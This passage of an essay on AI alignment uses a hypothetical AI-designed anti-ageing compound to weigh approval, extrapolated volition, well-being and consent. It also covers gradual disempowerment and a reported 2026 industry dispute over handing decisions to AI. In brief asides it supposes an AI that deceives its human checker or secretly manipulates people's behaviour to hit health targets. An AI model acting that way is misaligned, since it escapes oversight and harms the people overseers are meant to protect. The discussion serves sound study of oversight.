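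The ministry could judge this result by asking whether people approve when they see it, whether they would approve after informed reflection, whether their lives go well regardless of what anyone thinks, or whether they understood and consented to it.

Approval gives the ministry no clear answer. The users approve of what happened to them, but the people who refused the compound also approve of their choice, because they still love their children as they did before. If the ministry held a vote after ten years, the compound would win wherever most people had taken it and lose wherever most had refused it. A drug that only made people pleased with whatever happened would also do very well by this standard.

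The ministry could ignore any approval that the compound itself produced, but few of us ignore an educated person's approval of education, which also changes what people want. The value of such approval seems to depend on how the change happens. The prospect of living for centuries might lead people to think differently about their families for reasons they could explain. Or the compound might damage whatever in the brain forms attachments, leaving users with an injury they cannot feel.

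A trial could help distinguish these possibilities. If volunteers who wrongly believe they are taking the compound change too, the prospect of a long life is probably responsible. If only the volunteers who really take it change, the cause is chemical. But to know whether the chemical effect is an injury, pharmacologists would have to understand how the compound works, and they don't. The ministry therefore cannot judge this result properly without understanding the design, even with a perfect forecast.

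### What people would want if they knew more

The ministry can ask people who have not taken the drug, so that it does not count approval the drug itself produced. It would give them all the facts and plenty of time to reach a conclusion.

Yudkowsky proposed a much more ambitious version of this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, someone who wants a diamond picks box A, but the diamond is in box B, so in a sense they wanted box B. Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence should similarly work out what all of humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. It would also need more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to prevent something.

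This would work well if the compound caused cancer. Parents who took it without knowing that would be like the person who picked box A. They would want to avoid the cancer, and more knowledge would change only their choice of drug.

Reflection may not settle whether losing the special love for one's children would be an improvement, because the answer a father reaches could depend on the order in which he receives the same information. He might come to see the change as an improvement if he first reads arguments for caring equally about all children, but if he first met the teenage daughter of someone who had taken the compound, he might never take those arguments seriously.

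Even if everybody's reflection did settle, their conclusions might not combine. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three policies from best to worst:

- license for all, license for over-80s only, ban
- license for over-80s only, ban, license for all
- ban, license for all, license for over-80s only

Suppose two-thirds of people prefer a licence for all to a licence for over-80s only, two-thirds prefer a licence for over-80s only to a ban, and two-thirds prefer a ban to a licence for all. Whatever the ministry does, two-thirds of people would prefer one of the other options. Yudkowsky's superintelligence would hold back in such a case, but then people would keep dying of old age, which most of them may not want either.

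It is also unclear how anyone could check the extrapolation. Yudkowsky called the difficulty of explaining someone's extrapolated wishes to their present self "distance." If the distance is great enough, people are like the ants waiting for the Council's decision. He considered letting one person, a Last Judge, look at the predicted outcome and veto it. But the Last Judge would be a present-day person, who might be as horrified as the parents are and veto something they would eventually have been right to want.

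People could check short extrapolations. The AI system could predict, in a sealed document, what a thousand people would think of the compound after studying it for three months. Someone other than the system would have to choose what they read, or the system could steer them toward the answer it predicted. Accurate predictions would give the ministry good evidence that the system could extrapolate three months of reflection, but very little evidence about what people would think after a century.

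### Well-being and consent

Some philosophers think that a life goes well or badly regardless of what the person living it believes. If only happiness and suffering count, the compound is very good for its users, because they live much longer and are as happy as before. If loving one's children is good in itself, they lose something important, though centuries of health might make up for it. Someone who believes that people ought to care about all children equally might count the change as a benefit.

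If there are facts about what is good, a superintelligence may be better than we are at finding them. Conitzer thinks people who believe in such facts can feel more comfortable leaving decisions to it, but asks whether they would accept its answer if that answer were to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards. If there are no such facts, the system's verdict has no special authority. Either way, the ministry could not check the verdict, for the same reasons it cannot check an AI evaluator's verdict on safety.

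Consent is an easier standard for the ministry to meet. Patients can normally consent to a treatment without knowing how it works, provided they understand its likely benefits, its risks and the alternatives, and are free to refuse. Patients were agreeing to general anaesthesia long before anyone could explain it, so an incomprehensible mechanism does not by itself rule out consent to the compound.

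A mother could understand the sentence "you will no longer love your son more than other children" without knowing what that would be like. She could ask people who had taken the compound, but they would say they were glad. Still, people decide to have a first child without knowing how it will change them, and we usually accept that decision as theirs. If the ministry told her everything it knew and let her refuse, her consent would probably be good enough.

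Her son, though, would lose a mother who loved him specially, and he has not agreed to anything. The people who refuse the compound will also have to live in a society where most people took it. Even people who understand a treatment perfectly well and consent to it can be worse off for having it. Their consent shows that the ministry has treated them fairly, but not that the drug is beneficial.

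The standards lead to the most clearly different judgments if the ministry hides the effect on parents. The users would be just as pleased ten years later, and their lives would go just as well or badly, but nobody would have understood what they were consenting to. Most medicines don't raise this problem. A drug that cures an infection without changing what the patient wants meets all four standards, so regulators have rarely had to choose between them.

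### Judging ends and leaving the means

People might avoid some of these difficulties by judging only ends they understand, such as health, freedom and the ability to reverse course, and leaving the means to AI. *What Success Might Look Like* illustrates this with the story of Alice, who runs a company whose superintelligence, SuperMind, does research she cannot understand. Overnight, her assistant Bob, a copy of SuperMind, turns the research into models that she can explore and question. In the morning, they spend a few hours narrowing it to some key decisions, which she thinks about over lunch. She knows, for instance, that the company is building a huge data centre inside a mountain range, and what it is for, but not how the equipment works.

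The essay compares people in this world to wizards, who need to know what a spell does to the part of the world they care about but not how it works. In the sketch about seven red lines, the client's real goal was to sell more of a product, and discussing that with the expert would have been more useful than discussing the lines.

Alice does not have to rely on Bob alone. AI systems from another company check his work, Charlie, a human liaison officer, asks him questions, and much later other people review what AI systems did. People also keep the power to change the systems' goals. The essay argues that this is better than following an extrapolated volition for all time, because human values are vague and keep changing. It also leaves people free to adopt a better method if they find one.

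However, the essay assumes that researchers have solved the technical problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It accepts that Charlie would never catch a system that meant to deceive him. The story therefore describes what people could aim for, but it does not help the ministry decide whether its own adviser is like Bob.

The proposal fits the compound quite well for a ministry with an adviser like Bob. Ministers can understand death rates and disability, whether users are free to stop, and whether the government can withdraw the compound. Unlike the ants with the antifungal, they would not have to reject the compound just because they could not follow its chemistry.

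People could still choose the wrong outcome to measure. For example, ants would approve of the anteater farms if they counted dead anteaters, but not if they counted living ants. People could also overlook objectionable means. A system might achieve excellent health by secretly frightening people out of every risky hobby, and the health figures would not reveal it. *What Success Might Look Like* adds strict laws against some bad means, such as making dangerous pathogens, but people can write such laws only against means they have thought of.

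The power to withdraw a design is less useful if the design changes the people who hold that power. Once most voters had taken the compound, the government could still withdraw it, but they would no longer see any reason to. The ministry could prepare by asking some early users to stop for a few years. If their old feelings came back and they refused to start again, the ministry would have a strong warning while most people could still act on it. If the feelings never came back, the ministry would know the change was permanent.

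People can also lose control through many small steps that each look like an improvement. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they need people to work and take part. When AI does more of the work, governments and companies need people less, and votes and consumer choices may carry less weight. People might try to protect their economic power through the state, but companies that gained from replacing them could use their new wealth to influence the state too. The paper concludes that people could permanently lose their influence without any AI system setting out to take it.

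Suppose a hospital lets AI take over diagnosis, then staffing, then its budget. Patients get healthier each time, and the managers can always vote to reverse the last step. After thirty years they can still vote to do so, but nobody on the staff knows how to run the hospital without AI. An annual check on health, freedom and the right to reverse course would have found nothing wrong. To keep that knowledge, the managers would have had to practise running the hospital without AI from time to time, which would have made some patients' care worse.

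### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies publicly disputed how much people should leave to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Her unnamed sources said some employees agreed that people will do this, and in many cases should. Supporters argue that once AI has proved better than people at curing illness and averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep making those decisions. They compare it to giving up driving when self-driving cars are safer.

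Mills linked this view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview, Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. Mills also reported that Amodei said people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions than AI, and that Anthropic says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

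Executives at other companies objected to the idea. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, had already attacked what he calls the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will run society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball told an audience in October that people in the industry believe this because they think it is inevitable, not because they consider it good. He thinks they have overestimated how quickly AI displaces people, since they would have expected far more unemployment by now.

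Amodei answered the Axios report the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but distinguished it from letting AI complete particular tasks.

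His examples of such tasks were driving a car, writing software and designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that more automation is "clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives". But he would consider limits on AI that builds more powerful AI, and on uses that put many people out of work. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

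Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his previous remarks, although Castro writes that he pointed to essays and interviews in which he had supported democratic oversight. His remark about life-critical cases is consistent with his answer if he meant tasks such as driving or surgery. The economy in which AI distributes resources is harder to reconcile with his answer, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, but he had offered it only as a possibility. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit.

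*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes Scott Alexander, who wrote the story about the alchemists' guild, as saying that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for humanity. Teslo asks how anybody could establish that the AI was benevolent, and what part the consent of most of humanity would play. These are separate objections. A handover to a benevolent system might make almost everyone's life better, and they might all approve of it afterwards, but if a few people in California had arranged it, most of humanity would not have consented to it.

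On 30 November OpenAI proposed a different approach. Its statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The company suggests tracking progress by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

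(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would score 10, and better models score lower. The score does not measure whether people can understand what the model designs. OpenAI proposes that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to what the ministry needs. As Constantin points out, the proposal does not specify where that limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen if one did not. Also, a system weak enough to comply with a strict limit might never discover the ageing compound.

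Mowshowitz (2026, *Being Against Handoverism*) thinks most AI companies know that people do not want a handover, but that these companies have no better plan. The only better alternative he knows of is not building superintelligence.

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task is clear enough for a self-driving car, which takes its passengers where they ask to go. Designing the ageing compound is a task, and licensing it is governing. But if the ministers license whatever the system recommends because they cannot judge the compound, the system has in effect made both decisions, even though a minister signed the licence.
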